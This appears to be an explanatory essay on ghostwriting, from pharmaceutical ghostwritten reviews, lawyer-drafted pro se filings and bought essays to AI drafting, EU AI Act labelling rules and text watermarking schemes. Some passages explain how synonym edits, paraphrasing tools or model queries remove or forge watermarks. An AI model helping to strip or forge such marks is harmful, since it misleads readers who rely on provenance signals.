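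Some of the documents concern rofecoxib, the painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx and withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Joseph Ross and colleagues studied them for a 2008 article in the medical journal *JAMA* and found that Merck's staff and contractors had prepared manuscripts and then recruited academics as authors. According to Bartz, in *JAMA article on ghostwriting medical studies*, these academics were often listed first or second, and one document had "External author?" where the expert's name would go. Ross and colleagues also looked at 96 published articles. Of the 24 that reported clinical trials, 22 disclosed Merck's funding. Of the 72 reviews, only 36 disclosed either Merck's sponsorship or any payment to the author, although reviews depend much more on the author's judgment than trial reports do.

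Fugh-Berman (2010), in *The Haunting of Medical Journals*, describes the process at another company in more detail. More than 14,000 plaintiffs brought claims related to breast cancer against Wyeth, which made Prempro, a hormone treatment for menopausal women. About 1,500 documents from the litigation became public. They show that a firm called DesignWrite wrote the first draft of an article, revised it after comments from Wyeth, and only then sent the approved version to the "author". Any comments from the author went into the third draft. DesignWrite also helped submit the paper and answer the journal's reviewers. It charged $25,000 for each of four reports on clinical trials and $20,000, later $25,000, for a review. One plan referred to the reviews as "opinion leader–endorsed". Between 1997 and 2003, DesignWrite produced more than 50 peer-reviewed publications on this family of drugs.

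The articles promoted hormone treatment for uses with little evidence, such as preventing dementia, and played down the risk of breast cancer. In 2002 a large randomised trial showed that the treatment raised that risk and did not prevent heart disease. Fugh-Berman concludes that the articles almost certainly contributed to millions of women taking hormones they did not medically need. She was a paid expert witness in the litigation, and nobody can say how many prescriptions any one article caused. But the account of how the articles were produced rests on the companies' own emails and plans.

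A DesignWrite employee assured one of the academics, Sandra Leiblum, "You have complete editorial control of the paper". Leiblum used that control. She found factual errors in the outline, thought it overstated the role of hormones in sexuality after menopause, and refused to be an author until DesignWrite had made her many changes. Few people who sign ghostwritten text take as much care. Even so, the published article is on Fugh-Berman's list of ghostwritten reviews that carried marketing messages. Leiblum could correct the draft, but Wyeth and DesignWrite had already decided there should be an article on this subject.

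Wyeth's funding was sometimes disclosed. In 2001 the company paid about $413,000 for a meeting of experts, a journal supplement based on it and the supplement's accreditation as training for doctors. The supplement, which went to 128,000 physicians, acknowledged an "unrestricted educational grant" from Wyeth and said the opinions were the authors' own. It did not mention DesignWrite, which had drafted the articles around messages planned in advance. A doctor who read the acknowledgment would have learned who paid, but would have been misled about how much the company had influenced the articles.

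The company's hidden interest did more damage than the use of a writer. Readers would have lost very little if an academic had hired DesignWrite to tidy up an article on a drug that neither had a stake in. But doctors would have been just as badly informed if the academics had written every word themselves to Wyeth's outline. Many honest researchers use medical writers, especially when working in a second language.

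This is why journals settled on acknowledgment instead of a ban. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many journals follow, began asking authors to name whoever helped prepare a manuscript and whoever paid for the help. The funder's name is probably more useful to readers than the helper's. But acknowledgment depends on cooperation. One of DesignWrite's authors tried and failed to credit the ghostwriter as a co-author. *PLoS Medicine*'s editors returned to the subject in *Ghostwriting Revisited: New Perspectives but Few Solutions in Sight* (2011).

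### Court filings by people without a lawyer

American courts let people represent themselves ("pro se"), and judges tend to read their filings generously. Some of these people pay a lawyer to write a document, then sign and file it as their own. The judge, who is the main reader, sees only the litigant's name.

In *Duran v. Carris* (2001), the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit ruled that a lawyer who ghostwrote Arthur Duran's appeal brief and Duran himself had both made a misrepresentation. It required any lawyer who ghostwrites such a brief to sign it. Courts read filings generously for people who have no legal help, and a lawyer who doesn't sign avoids the duties that come with a signature. Prison Legal News' *attorney ghost writing must be disclosed* identified a problem for states that had closed their prison law libraries and relied on lawyers to ghostwrite prisoners' filings.

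Hidden help isn't always an attempt to gain an advantage. In April 2001 the Tenth Circuit considered an appeal in which a Mr Barnett had signed his brief as his own work, although a federal public defender was involved. The lower court had ordered the public defender's office to represent him, but its clerk had not forwarded the order.

Lawyers' associations had long agreed with the Tenth Circuit. The Tennessee Board of Professional Responsibility's *2007-F-153* (2007), an opinion the board later vacated, quotes a 1978 American Bar Association view that extensive hidden help is improper if it lets a litigant falsely appear to have none. New York Legal Ethics' *Ethics of Ghost Lawyering* describes a 1987 opinion in which New York City's bar association proposed marking ghostwritten documents "Prepared by Counsel", which would disclose a lawyer's help without naming the lawyer. The association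 worried that a judge would otherwise waste effort protecting a litigant who already had a lawyer.

In 2007 the ABA changed its position, which the New York County Lawyers Association (NYCLA) links to a wider trend among ethics committees. The ABA's *Undisclosed Legal Assistance to Pro Se Litigants* (2007), also known as Formal Opinion 07-446, allows lawyers to help with filings and concludes that the help "need not be disclosed", as quoted in the ABA Journal. The law firm McGuireWoods quotes the central reason: help behind the scenes is "not material to the merits of litigation". An argument about a contract is equally sound whoever wrote it, and the opposing side will attack it either way. A judge who sees that a filing is professional work can also stop reading it generously, so the litigant gains no unfair benefit. In 2011 another federal appeals court, the Second Circuit in New York,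 also declined to punish a lawyer for ghostwriting.

The two positions differ because the ABA treats the filing as a set of arguments, which the court can test, while the Tenth Circuit also treats it as evidence that the person who filed it needs some latitude.

Chatbots weaken one part of the ABA's case, the claim that a judge can recognise a lawyer's work by its quality. A tenant fighting an eviction can now file a professional-looking document that no lawyer has seen and that cites two cases that don't exist. If the judge stopped reading it generously because it was polished, the tenant would lose leniency they still need. But the Tenth Circuit's concern about lawyers who dodge their duties doesn't apply, because a chatbot has no law licence.

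### Bought essays

People often define plagiarism as taking someone's words without permission, but that definition doesn't cover a student who buys an essay, because the writer agreed to sell it.

In the comments on *Academic ghostwriting*, a 2010 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, one reader thought ghostwriting was fine if the piece states the position that the named author wants to take publicly. The post's author agreed that signers must take responsibility, but noted that the main way to get into trouble is to use text that legally belongs to someone else. This account describes corporate and political writing fairly, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with a bought essay.

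Plagiarism can wrong both the writer and the teacher. The writer loses credit, but the writer's consent puts that right. The teacher reads the essay as evidence of what the student can do, and the writer can't consent on the teacher's behalf, just as a friend's willingness to take your driving test doesn't make you a safe driver. Other students also lose out when grades decide who gets a place or a job. McHenry makes the same complaint about academics who win promotion with ghostwritten publications. In England, it has been an offence since 2022 to provide ghostwritten essays to students for money.

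When someone asked whether Wyeth could reuse papers it had already commissioned, Gerald Burr, an employee, replied that swapping the name on a published article wouldn't do, but that they could "plagiarize the way we did" in college. He suggested giving the new authors the ghostwriter's version, from before the previous author had changed it, and letting them modify that. Because Wyeth had full rights to its ghostwriter's drafts, this wouldn't have taken anyone's words without permission, but doctors would still have mistaken two versions of one company draft for the views of two independent experts.

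Whether ghostwriting is acceptable depends on the reader's consent. If a teacher who is testing whether students can build an argument lets them use a chatbot for the prose, the essay misleads nobody. An audience that knows about speechwriters and doesn't mind has given something close to the same permission, but the doctors who read Wyeth's supplement gave no such permission.

### Four factors

Whether people accept hidden ghostwriting depends mostly on whether readers expect a hidden writer, whether an undisclosed party has a stake in the text, what readers take the text to prove, and whether they can check it.

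| Practice | Do readers expect a hidden writer? | Is there a hidden interest? | What do readers take the text to prove? | Can readers check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political speech | Usually | Seldom; the writer works for the speaker | What the speaker will stand by, and sometimes character | Partly, by watching what the speaker does |
| Medical review | No | Yes, in the Merck and Wyeth cases | An independent expert's judgment | Rarely |
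| Self-represented filing | Courts disagree | Seldom; the lawyer works for the litigant | The merits only (ABA), or also a need for latitude (Tenth Circuit) | Yes, with an opponent's help |
| Student essay | No | Seldom | The student's own ability | Only by questioning the student |

The main excuse for ghostwriting speeches is that audiences expect it, but this excuse has limits. If it became common knowledge that half of all students buy their essays, teachers would no longer be misled about particular students, but they would also stop learning anything from essays, including the honest ones. Doctors would be in the same position if they assumed that drug companies wrote every review.

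Proof of skill seems to override the other three. A bought essay usually has no hidden sponsor, and the teacher may be able to check every fact in it, but it is still worthless as evidence of the student's skill. Proof of sincerity works similarly. A condolence letter contains almost no facts to check, and the recipient mainly wants to know that the sender cared enough to write it.

When a text consists mainly of claims or arguments, it matters more whether readers can check it. This explains why people worry less about a lawyer secretly writing a brief than about a drug company secretly writing a medical review. The opposing lawyer will check the brief for mistakes, but a family doctor with ten minutes between patients will not reanalyse the trials behind the review.

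### Where AI drafting fits

AI drafting has no row in the table because its place depends on what the person does with the text. If the health director from the measles example uses a chatbot to write the weekly case bulletin, hardly anyone will care, because readers expect an office to produce it and read it for the figures. Using a chatbot to write to the parents of a child who has died is different, even if the letter is well written, because the parents would take it as a sign of the director's own sympathy.

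The measles column falls between a speech and a medical review. Like a speech, it commits a public official to a policy, and many readers would guess that a press officer had helped. But parents also read it as a doctor reads a review, for an expert's judgment that they can't easily check. Unlike Wyeth's reviews, the column had no one with a product to sell planning its message. The director supplied part of the judgment parents were counting on by checking the vaccination figures, but whatever the director didn't think about came from the chatbot.

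Unlike a human ghostwriter, a chatbot has no reputation to build and no claim to credit, so the part of plagiarism that concerns the writer mostly doesn't apply. Writers whose work was used to train the model may have a complaint, but mainly against the provider. Teachers can still object to a chatbot's essay for the same reasons they object to a bought one, because those reasons never depended on whether the seller minded.

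Cost matters more. At $20,000 a review, only organisations with a strong interest in the message paid for ghostwritten medical articles, and speechwriters mostly worked for people important enough to need them. Listeners could guess from a speaker's position whether someone else had written the speech. A chatbot draft costs almost nothing, so a backbencher, a student or someone replying to strangers on Reddit can have one, and a person's position is no longer a reliable clue. People may come to expect chatbot use, and "everyone uses it" is already a common defence. If they do, people who write their own condolence letters will have trouble getting credit for it.

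Human ghostwriting also leaves witnesses. DesignWrite's staff wrote emails, kept drafts and argued with authors, and 1,500 documents eventually became public. A speechwriter can resign or write a memoir. When someone drafts alone with a chatbot, often the only other record is a chat history that the user can delete. Oliver's speech was an exception because he read part of the record aloud.

A human ghostwriter usually serves one client at a time, while millions of people use the same few models. Wyeth needed monthly meetings to get its messages into more than 50 publications. A slight political or medical slant in a model can reach far more texts than that without anyone planning it, and the people who sign them would have no sponsor to declare.

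## What does the company behind the model owe the reader?

When the health director drafts the measles column alone with a chatbot, the chatbot's provider is the only other party that could leave evidence of it, and it can put that evidence in the wording. EU law has required providers to mark AI text since 2 August 2026, and China requires it too.

### Article 50(2)

Article 50(2) of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as is technically feasible.

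The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets this, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle it. The Commission treats marking and detection as separate duties, so a provider that watermarks its text but gives nobody a way to detect the watermark has not complied. It also counts everyone likely to come across a text as a beneficiary, so the provider owes the mark to the parent as well as to regulators. Companies based elsewhere have the same duties if people use their systems' output in the EU. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

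A provider doesn't have to mark text when its system only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. Systems that the law authorises for fighting crime are also exempt. The Commission's examples of exempt help are grammar and spelling correction, light polishing that leaves the style alone, and translation. Summaries must be marked, and so must rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning. Hausmann's column, which AI condensed from a longer draft, probably counts as a summary.

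The exception depends on whether the meaning changes, so it surprisingly covers a good translation, even though the machine chooses every word. The provider therefore doesn't have to mark the Spanish version of a column, the version a director who reads no Spanish is least able to check.

Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code drafted by independent experts. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page says the code adds no duties to those in the Act. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reported in July that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had confirmed the code as adequate. According to the United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof*, the code exempts text shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, from marking. Many replies in a Reddit question session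 like Rob Ashton's would be too short to need a mark.

Providers whose systems were already on the market on 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and nobody has to mark text from before August. The lack of a mark on a column from last spring is therefore not evidence of whether a machine wrote it.

### Counting favoured words

The easiest method for watermarking text to follow is still the one John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published in 2023. A language model writes one token at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability, and software draws one at random according to those odds. Kirchenbauer's method uses a key and the preceding token to divide the model's vocabulary into two lists, and slightly raises the odds of everything on the favoured list. The division changes at every step, so no particular word becomes suspiciously common. Anyone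 with the key can reconstruct the lists and count how many tokens in a text came from the favoured list.

Suppose the two lists are equal in size and, for simplicity, that each token is a word. If someone who has never heard of the lists writes 200 words, about 100 will be on the favoured list by chance. The count varies from text to text, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7.1. If the detector finds 140 favoured words, that is 40 more than chance predicts, or about 5.7 standard deviations, a measure called the z-score. Fewer than one in a hundred million unmarked texts of this length would reach 140.

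If somebody rewrites the second half, the untouched 100 words still contain about 70 favoured ones, while the new 100 contain about 50, as any human text would. The total is 120 and the z-score about 2.8. Chance would produce a score that high in roughly one in 350 texts, which is reason enough to ask about a single essay but a poor basis for accusing anyone when checking several thousand.

The detector works much better on longer text. At the same rate, the 600-word measles column would contain 420 favoured words and score about 9.8. If the director's two altered sentences came to 40 words, the score would fall only to about 9.1, and replacing half the column would still leave it at 4.9.

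### The schemes that providers use

Kirchenbauer's method changes the odds at each word. Many later methods keep the model's odds the same on average and change only the source of the randomness. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves are just as unpredictable to the players, but someone who knows pi could recognise the sequence afterwards. *TTMark* (2026) defines this approach, known as distortion-free watermarking, more precisely as one in which the odds, averaged over all possible keys, are identical to the unwatermarked model's.

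Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, a distortion-free watermarking scheme that Google DeepMind published in 2024. Google tested SynthID-Text by watermarking some of its Gemini chatbot's responses, and found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings between watermarked and unwatermarked responses.

OpenAI has its own scheme, textGrain. The Chinese newspaper report *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026) gives a simplified example from Li Xiang, the textGrain paper's first author. A model is about to finish a sentence on the weather and gives "warm" and "cold" equal odds. Half of all keys raise "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged across all keys, the two words remain equally likely, but under any single key the model's choice is less random. textGrain measures that loss of randomness and keeps it within a limit. The French company Mistral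 published another scheme on 2 December 2026. Its *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports that the detector finds 91–95% of marked texts while wrongly flagging one unmarked text in a thousand.

All of these methods work only where the model can choose between several acceptable words. Anthropic's example is a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work, the *Principia*, where the only acceptable next word is "Mathematica". In the measles column, the age for the second dose and the clinic's telephone number carry almost no signal, and the sentences that reassure parents carry most of it. The mark is therefore weakest in the facts, which the director checked.

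Editing also weakens detection, and by more than the half-rewritten example suggests. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI's own tests of a detector meant to wrongly flag no more than 1% of unmarked texts. It found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones, but did substantially worse on mathematics. 樊 adds that when the testers replaced 10% of the words in a 400-token text with synonyms, detection fell from 92% to 66%. Replacing 25% reduced it to 17%.

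Scattered changes probably do so much damage because each word choice depends on both the key and the words before it, so one new word spoils the signal for several words after it. If each choice depended on the previous four words, swapping a random 10% of the words would leave about 59% of the choices intact, and swapping 25% would leave about 24%. Rewriting a single block does much less damage, because the words outside it still follow the same words as before.

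A director who improves a word here and there throughout the draft will erase the watermark sooner than one who replaces the whole ending, and one who publishes the draft unread will preserve it perfectly. The watermark does not fade in proportion to human effort. A paraphrasing program can remove it with no effort from the director, and an afternoon spent checking vaccination figures may leave it intact.

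### Who marks text, and who can check

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the 82 organisations that signed the code's section for providers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*. They have carried it out in different ways.

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes the broadest policy. Text from every supported Claude model carries a watermark wherever Anthropic offers the model, including through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The watermark now also covers models released before August, but it may be unreliable on several of them if a developer changes the settings that control randomness. Anthropic says it marks text worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region.

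OpenAI announced on 5 October that it would watermark eligible text from ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, in the EU over the following weeks. Outside the EU the watermark is off by default, but businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can switch it on for selected models anywhere. A health director in Ohio would probably send the newspaper a marked column if they used Claude and an unmarked one if they used ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. Google already watermarks most of its AI-generated text with SynthID, according to Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI generated text*.

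An April 2023 survey helps explain OpenAI's caution. Willison (2024) quoted a report on internal documents about the survey, in which nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it watermarked text and a rival didn't. A law that also binds rivals removes much of that problem, at least inside the EU. But it can do little about false accusations, which 69% of users in the same survey expected detection to cause.

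The fear of false accusations also helps to explain who may use the detectors. Anthropic's is in a private preview for eligible organisations, such as regulators, police, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, schools and universities, and EU civil society groups. It is also open to some businesses that must check their own Claude output. OpenAI considers applications from researchers and expert organisations case by case, and keeps its tool off the public web because of missed watermarks and false positives. Images, audio and video are much easier to check. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a public tool for images and audio, and Romero (2026), in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*, reported the full release of Google's detector for images and videos. A parent could check whether the photograph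 beside the measles column came from one of these systems, but could not check the column itself.

This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's reading of the law, under which a provider must make the means of detection available to people who may encounter the text. However, the Commission lets providers rely on their own detectors until common standards exist. Anthropic also says its list of eligible organisations follows from its commitments under the code, which the Commission has approved, so regulators seem unlikely to object soon.

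Companies have good reason to restrict access to their watermark detectors. The Maryland researchers ran a commercial detector, with a claimed error rate of 0.01%, on 186,000 newspaper articles. At OpenAI's target error rate of 1%, checking that many articles could wrongly flag more than 1,800 that carry no watermark. If the detector were public, teachers and employers would routinely run such checks, and anyone could edit a text until it passed.

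Still, a parent who wanted to know whether a text was machine-written would have to find a fact-checker, who would have to check with several companies. Each provider has its own key, so Anthropic's detector finds nothing in a text from ChatGPT. The Commission wants a detector that works across providers, but none exists yet for text.

### Proofreading, translation and forgery

Anthropic warns that a mark shows only that Claude may have processed a text. People use Claude to proofread, translate and summarise, and the output can carry a mark even if someone else supplied the ideas and original wording. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, concluded that the company was marking the kinds of help that the law exempts, including grammar fixes.

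Anthropic's explanation of the mechanism, published the next day, suggests that Stan's point about grammar is overstated. When Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, nearly every word is the writer's, and the watermark can attach only to Claude's few corrections, which may not be enough to detect. Stan is right about translation, because Claude chooses every word. The table compares the Commission's examples with Anthropic's explanation for a text of a few hundred words.

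| What the chatbot did | Does Article 50(2) require a mark? | Would Claude's watermark show up? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected grammar and punctuation | No | Often not |
| Polished the wording lightly | No | Possibly |
| Translated the text | No | Yes |
| Summarised it | Yes | Yes, if the summary is long enough |
| Rewrote its style, structure and meaning | Yes | Yes |
| Drafted it from a prompt | Yes | Yes |
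| Suggested an angle for a column that the director then wrote by hand | Only in the chatbot's reply | Not in the column |

Providers can still mark exempt translations, since the exceptions only remove the duty to do so. Because a mark could come from a translation, an editor who finds one in an essay by someone writing in a second language should ask how the writer used Claude before assuming anything.

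A watermark can also be forged. According to the United Nations University, researchers at ETH Zurich showed in 2024 that they could query watermarked models and learn enough about the schemes to remove the marks from AI text or add them to human text. They succeeded more than 80% of the time, for under $50 in each case. Experts had considered the tested schemes secure at the time, though the ones in use in late 2026 may resist better. Someone who wanted to embarrass the health director could still try it, and the director would have a hard time proving the mark false.

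### After the director signs

EU law also requires whoever publishes the text to label it visibly in some cases. Article 50(4) applies to some AI text about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. The provider's duty has no such exception. If the director and newspaper were in the EU and met the conditions for the exception, the column could appear without a label, but the watermark would stay in the words through every copy and paste until somebody edited it out.

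The invisible mark doesn't count as a label, either. *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*, a note by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, points out that the Commission has said so explicitly for deepfakes and argues that the same principle should apply to text. If the waiver didn't apply, the newspaper could not skip the label just because Anthropic had already marked the column.

The watermark stays in the text when someone adopts it, but it doesn't show whether anyone has. If the director had forwarded the column unread, it would carry much the same watermark as the version with checked figures. The Commission says the marking duty concerns how content was made, not who made it, and tells providers not to process information about the creator for this purpose. Anthropic's watermark doesn't identify the user, so the parent can learn whom to call only from the byline. The company also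 says the watermark doesn't affect who is legally responsible for the text.

The watermark may be more useful to the editor. In a dispute like the one over Santiago Schnell's essay, a newspaper with access to the provider's own detector would have firmer evidence that ChatGPT had handled the text, if the text carried a watermark. That evidence still couldn't settle the dispute. Anthropic concedes that its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and Li says that textGrain can't measure the human and AI shares of a passage. The editor would have a reason to ask Schnell how he used ChatGPT, but would still have to rely on his answer.

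### Honesty rules for text written on request

Providers also decide how honest their models should be. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, which the company uses in training, distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones. A sincere assertion is a claim that Claude presents as true in its own voice. A performative assertion is one that both Claude and the user understand is not Claude's own view, such as a line in a persuasive essay that the user requested. Claude's honesty rules apply only to sincere assertions. Whether Claude should help with a misleading text depends instead on the harm the text might do.

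If the director asks Claude, "At what age do children get the second dose?", the answer is a sincere assertion. If the director asks for a column in the director's own voice and the column says "I urge every parent to check their child's record", Claude hasn't urged anyone to do anything. This fits Goffman's roles quite well, since the model supplies the words and the director is the principal. But if the same wrong age appeared in both the answer and the column, it would clearly be Claude's own claim only in the answer. The director therefore has a reason beyond accuracy to ask about the figures separately.

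Under the constitution, Claude must also never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Article 50(1) separately requires that people who interact directly with an AI system be informed that they are doing so. Both rules protect people who are talking to an AI. The parent is reading a newspaper column, so neither applies, and the only person the parent can ask about it is the director.

Providers have tried to cover that gap with promises from their users. OpenAI's 2023 terms of use forbade people to represent ChatGPT's output as human-written. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy required businesses that use Claude to advise consumers in fields such as law and health care to have a qualified professional review the output, and to disclose the use of AI. OpenAI's rule is broader, but it is unclear what it requires of the health director. A byline shows whose position the column is. It is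 arguable whether it also implies that the director wrote the column personally, though people don't usually read a politician's byline that way.

The user makes these promises to the provider, and the parent can't enforce them. The provider can close an account, but it seldom learns where a text ended up. The watermark doesn't help, because OpenAI's detector, like Anthropic's, reports only whether the mark is there, not who asked for the text. That design protects people who have good reasons to keep their chatbot use private, but it also means that a provider that finds its watermark in a column whose byline breaks its terms can't tell from the mark which customer to contact.

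## When does human review end the legal duty to label?

Providers must mark machine-written text however carefully somebody checks it afterwards. Visible labels work differently. Some laws let people publish a chatbot's text without a label if somebody has reviewed it properly and somebody answers for it. The most important of these laws is the second half of Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. It covers text "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". (The first half covers deepfakes, and reviewing a deepfake doesn't remove the duty to label it.)

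Signing a text isn't enough to end the duty to label it. Druckenmiller's signature would meet at most one of the EU's two conditions, because a name doesn't show that anyone checked the piece. The rule can be tested on the measles column by assuming that the health director works in an EU town.

### Which texts need a label

The duty belongs to the deployer, the person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority and not for a purely personal activity. In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission explains that having authority means taking responsibility for deciding to use the system and for how it is used. Employees who follow their employer's instructions are not separate deployers, so when the director prompts a chatbot at work, the health department is the deployer and must give readers the label.

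The newspaper may have no duty to label the column. The Commission doesn't treat a company as a deployer if it only passes on AI text that someone else produced, though it strongly encourages such companies to keep any existing label. A local paper that prints the column without using AI on it probably isn't a deployer, but press codes or other laws might still require it to add a label.

Private individuals are mostly outside the rule too. The Commission's examples include students who generate their homework and people who spread deepfakes on social media in a personal capacity. Anyone who regularly makes money from the activity counts as a professional. A parent who uses a chatbot to write a post against the measles vaccine probably doesn't have to label it, even if ten thousand people share it, but the department might have to label its accurate reply.

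A text counts as published when a fairly large, open-ended number of unrelated people could read it, even if they have to pay. Private letters and pages on an organisation's internal network don't count. The Commission also excludes a consultant's advice to a client on following regulations. On that reasoning, a rule like this would not have required Deloitte to tell the Australian employment department about GPT-4o when it delivered its report.

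The text must also aim to inform the public. The Commission counts conveying opinions as well as facts, so a guest column qualifies. Public-interest subjects include politics, public services, the courts, health, the environment and consumer safety, along with economic, scientific and cultural developments that people might debate. The rule doesn't cover an AI-written fantasy novel, but it does cover a weather service's AI-written storm warning on social media and the AI-altered parts of a lifestyle website's article on which diets help with a disease.

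The measles column is clearly covered, and would be even if the chatbot had written it in July, as long as the newspaper first printed it in August or later.

### What counts as review

The column can still appear without a label if someone has reviewed it or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The Commission reads human review as a deliberate examination of the text's substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, with fact-checking as the minimum. Editorial control is the authority to approve, change or reject a text because of its content, and an editor has to exercise it. This is stricter than the test in *Janus*, under which holding ultimate authority over a statement was enough to make someone its maker. An editor-in-chief who could have stopped the measles column but never opened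 it would not have exercised editorial control.

Human review and editorial control require slightly different qualifications. A paediatric nurse has the knowledge to review a column about measles. The newspaper's editor may know little about vaccines but can exercise editorial control, because the Commission defines control by authority and by attention to the facts and sources. It doesn't say how much an editor must know about the subject.

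Correcting spelling does not count as human review, and neither does having a second AI system check the first one's work. An editorial policy that nobody applied to the text does not count either, nor does quick approval by an editor who hasn't engaged with the content. In one of the Commission's examples, a publisher must label its articles because AI writes them, another AI system reviews and edits them, and a human editor checks only the grammar.

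The Commission doesn't rule out review by the person who prompted the chatbot. Its examples of exempt text include AI-written safety warnings that a public official approves before publication and for which the civil protection agency is responsible. The director could therefore count as the column's reviewer, and is well qualified for it. But the director checked only the vaccination figures. If nobody checked the clinic's opening hours or the age for the second dose, the column may well fall short of the minimum, despite the director's expertise.

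The provider doesn't have to watermark a translation, but the Commission's examples of exempt text include an AI translation of a human-written article only if someone has reviewed the translation. An unreviewed one apparently needs a label. A director who reads no Spanish can't review the Spanish version of the column, so the department would have to find a colleague who can or print the label. This protects the parents who read that page better than the watermark rule does.

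Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including the review. An individual, an editorial board or a company can hold it. The Commission says the responsible person's or organisation's identity and contact details should be public and easy to find, for instance in a website's legal notices or where a newspaper lists its publisher. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *Who has to say it was AI?*, which introduces a study of how European newsrooms apply the rule, says the Act doesn't appear to require an outlet to name its responsible editor.

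Both can be right, because the Commission's guidelines are not binding. The European Commission (2026) approved their content on 20 July but said they would apply only after it had formally adopted them in every language. The duty itself was to begin on 2 August.

### Four versions of the measles column

In the simplest version, the newspaper's editor reads the column, compares its figures with the health ministry's, calls the director about the age for the second dose, and could refuse to print it. The company that owns the paper is legally responsible for publishing the column, and the paper prints the company's name and address. The column needs no label, although a chatbot wrote nearly all of it.

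The guidelines don't require the director to tell the editor about the chatbot, but the department would be unwise to keep quiet. The department must label the column if the exception doesn't apply, and it can't see how carefully the editor read it. An editor who knows about the chatbot is also more likely to look for the right mistakes, such as the invented citations that the signers missed.

Next, suppose the director skims the column and posts it on the town's website. The town is legally responsible for the website, so the responsibility condition is probably met, but the review condition is not. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?*, a law firm's guide to the transparency rules, concludes that a skim before publication isn't enough, and the Commission's exclusion of cursory approval supports this. The department therefore has to label the column. If the director spent half an hour checking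 it instead, the department could post the same text without a label.

A column can also lose its exemption after the editor approves it. Suppose a colleague on the website team asks a chatbot to cut the approved text from 600 words to 400. The Commission treats text that AI has modified, supplemented or reformulated after editorial sign-off as AI text again, and any substantive change voids the exception. The newspaper is now a deployer itself because its staff used the chatbot, so it also has a duty to label the text. It can leave the label off if the editor reads and checks the shorter version.

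An AI abridgement of a column needs a label unless somebody has checked it, even if a person wrote every word of the original. Once checked, even a column that a chatbot drafted from one line needs no label. It is unclear how large a change after sign-off must be to count as substantive. Correcting "measels" surely doesn't void the review, but a newspaper's software might also rewrite headlines or add a summary above the article. The Commission gives AI summaries as an example of text that needs a label unless somebody has reviewed it.

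Finally, suppose the director sends the column only to the department's 15 nurses in a closed chat group. The text isn't published, so the director has no duty to label it, even if nobody read it before it was sent. If one of the nurses copies it to a public page, the nurse is passing on AI text that someone else produced, and probably isn't a deployer either. The nurses may repeat the advice to parents all week, so they need an accurate text as much as the newspaper's readers do, though they at least know whom to ask about it.

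### The Code and the missing logs

The voluntary Code of Practice covers deployers as well as providers. Deployers who sign it agree to put the letters "AI" where readers will notice them immediately, for example near the headline. They can use a free EU icon, which comes in versions marked "generated" and "modified".

The Code also covers organisations that want to leave the label off. According to the summary by Munch (2026) in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, media companies that already work under editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. Other organisations, including the health department, need a policy for review or editorial control. The policy must give the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and outline the measures and staff that ensure review happens. Signatories publish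 the contact details, but they don't have to record the review of any particular text.

The record-keeping requirement changed during drafting. Under the first draft, from December 2025, organisations that relied on the exception were to keep logs identifying the human reviewer and the date of approval, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025). Creatives Unite's *The EU is drafting rules to identify AI-generated content* adds that they were also to record the review measures and a reference to the final approved version. Under this draft, an organisation without these records had to label the text.

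In March 2026, the *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) asked only for "minimal documentation" showing that review had taken place. The chairs explained that they had made voluntary the parts of the first draft that went beyond the Act. The final Code, published in June, states that signatories need not document individual reviews.

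Dropping the logs is legally defensible because the Act requires review, not proof of review for each text. But the December version would have helped with the column that the website team shortened. If the newspaper had kept a reference to the 600 words the editor approved, anyone comparing it with the 400 words on the website would have seen the difference. A policy describing the newspaper's usual procedure wouldn't show that the column had changed.

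Regulators may still expect more than the Code calls for. A bill in Luxembourg would put the country's media authority, ALIA, in charge of these duties. ALIA lists validation by an identifiable person, the power to amend or reject the AI's text, and a record of those interventions as signs of genuine oversight. A department that followed only the final Code might have no such record to show an inspector.

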